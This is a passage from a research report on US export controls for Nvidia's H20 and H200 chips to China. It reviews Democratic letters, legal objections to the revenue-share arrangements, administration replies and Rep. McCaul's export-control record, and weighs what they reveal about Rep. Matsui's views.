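The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Searches did not find Matsui's vote, though the House Clerk will have recorded it. Her vote would be weak evidence of her views on chip sales, because the bill authorises $1.15 trillion in spending and, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), also contains the SAVE America Act, a Republican measure on voter eligibility that could by itself lead a Democrat to vote no. One of the bill's chip provisions would stop the Pentagon from buying certain Chinese-made chips, but that provision does not govern which chips China may buy.

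### Who signed the letters

Matsui did not sign any of four prominent letters from Democrats about the controls. Three of them had only two signers each, so nearly all of her colleagues didn't sign those either. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2025 to protest the reversal on the H20 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Amo and Meeks wrote to Lutnick about the H200 in January 2026.

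All 15 signers of the September 2025 letter about the government's 15% share of H20 sales served on Ways and Means, the tax committee (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). Matsui is not on that committee, and there is no sign that anyone asked her to join the letter, so it is unsurprising that she did not sign, whatever she thought of the arrangement.

In August 2024, Zoe Lofgren and Alex Padilla, both California Democrats, asked BIS to pause new unilateral controls until it could show that they would not damage American competitiveness, though they supported targeted controls on advanced technology (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). They said Japanese and Dutch companies were taking business from American toolmakers, including Lam Research and KLA in California. ASML's revenue in China had risen 161% between 2022 and 2023. They also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study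 that found the controls had caused "significant collateral damage" to American firms and encouraged Chinese innovation.

Democrats were thus criticising the controls for different reasons. Even if Matsui generally agreed with her party, that would not show which of these concerns she shared.

### The case against the H20 and H200 sales

Krishnamoorthi and Meeks objected most to the administration using security rules as leverage in trade talks. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the government based its controls on national security and foreign policy. A month later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip". The two Democrats argued that the administration either was now selling China a dangerous product or had restricted an American company to gain bargaining power. They also warned that allies would doubt Washington's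 sincerity when asked to limit their own sales.

On the H200, Amo and Meeks emphasised military use and the American lead in compute. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, and the Justice Department had itself called the smuggled chips "integral to modern military applications". The lawmakers cited projections that China could not make a chip as powerful as the H200 until 2028, and said the H200 had six times the processing power of chips allowed under existing thresholds. The H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20, but only about three times the main threshold.

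Sánchez and her colleagues argued that the 15% share of H20 revenue was illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export control law forbids fees in connection with a licence application. Amo and Meeks also cited the 2018 law against the 25% share of H200 sales, and added that the revenue would give officials a reason to approve too many chips.

The legal argument is stronger against the H20 arrangement than against the H200 payment, which is an import tariff and does not look like a tax on exports. Critics can still argue that the H200 payment is in substance a licence fee, because companies make it only to reach Chinese customers. The worry about incentives applies to both.

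### The replies from the administration and Nvidia

Bessent defended the H20 sales by saying that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip. He said in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* that refusing to sell would hurt Nvidia and push customers in China and elsewhere towards non-American suppliers. Sacks called the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip". Huang wanted civilian AI models around the world to run best on American technology. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, and Huang dismissed worries about military use as overblown. According to Talking Points Memo, the New York Times reported that the Chinese military had openly sought Nvidia chips since 2019, which does not necessarily contradict Nvidia's claim.

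The argument based on equivalent Chinese chips is much weaker for the H200, because China has nothing comparable if the projections that Amo and Meeks cite are right. Even a good Chinese substitute would only help companies that could get enough of it, and FDD Action puts 2025 shipments of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 800,000, against roughly five million Nvidia Blackwells.

In 2026 Beijing restricted imports of the H200 after Washington had approved the sales, which also counts against the idea of keeping China dependent on American chips. FDD Action's analysts argue that Xi's push for self-reliance predates nearly all the controls and would continue without them. But the restrictions also kept the sales small, so China gained less computing power from them than opponents had feared, and neither side's prediction has been properly tested.

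In September 2026 the White House told Roll Call that it had put in place the most rigorous export controls in modern history. When asked about chip curbs in November, Bessent replied, "We just need them enforced" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*).

### Michael McCaul's record

McCaul, Matsui's partner on the CHIPS for America Act, has been far more outspoken on export controls. They were part of his job as the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee from 2019 until January 2025, including two years as chair. At a committee meeting in April 2026, he promoted his own bill, H.R. 8284. It would require a presumption of denial for sensitive technology exports and give the departments of Defense, State and Energy a permanent role in decisions, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026).

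The bill would also make BIS turn its private letters to companies, like the one that restricted the H20, into public rules. McCaul argued that when the letters are private, a competitor can carry on without knowing that the rules have changed.

McCaul also spoke for the MATCH Act, complaining that allied companies were selling China tools that American companies could not sell them. Lofgren and Padilla had made much the same complaint two years earlier, but they wanted a pause in new unilateral controls. McCaul wanted to give allies 150 days to agree to match American restrictions and, if they refused, to control the American technology inside their machines.

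McCaul and Matsui both voted for the Remote Access Security Act, but that does not show that she shares his other positions. Their joint statement welcoming the first CHIPS award in December 2023 did not mention export controls, even though McCaul then chaired the committee that oversees them. He clearly had views on the subject, so the omission is not evidence that Matsui had none.
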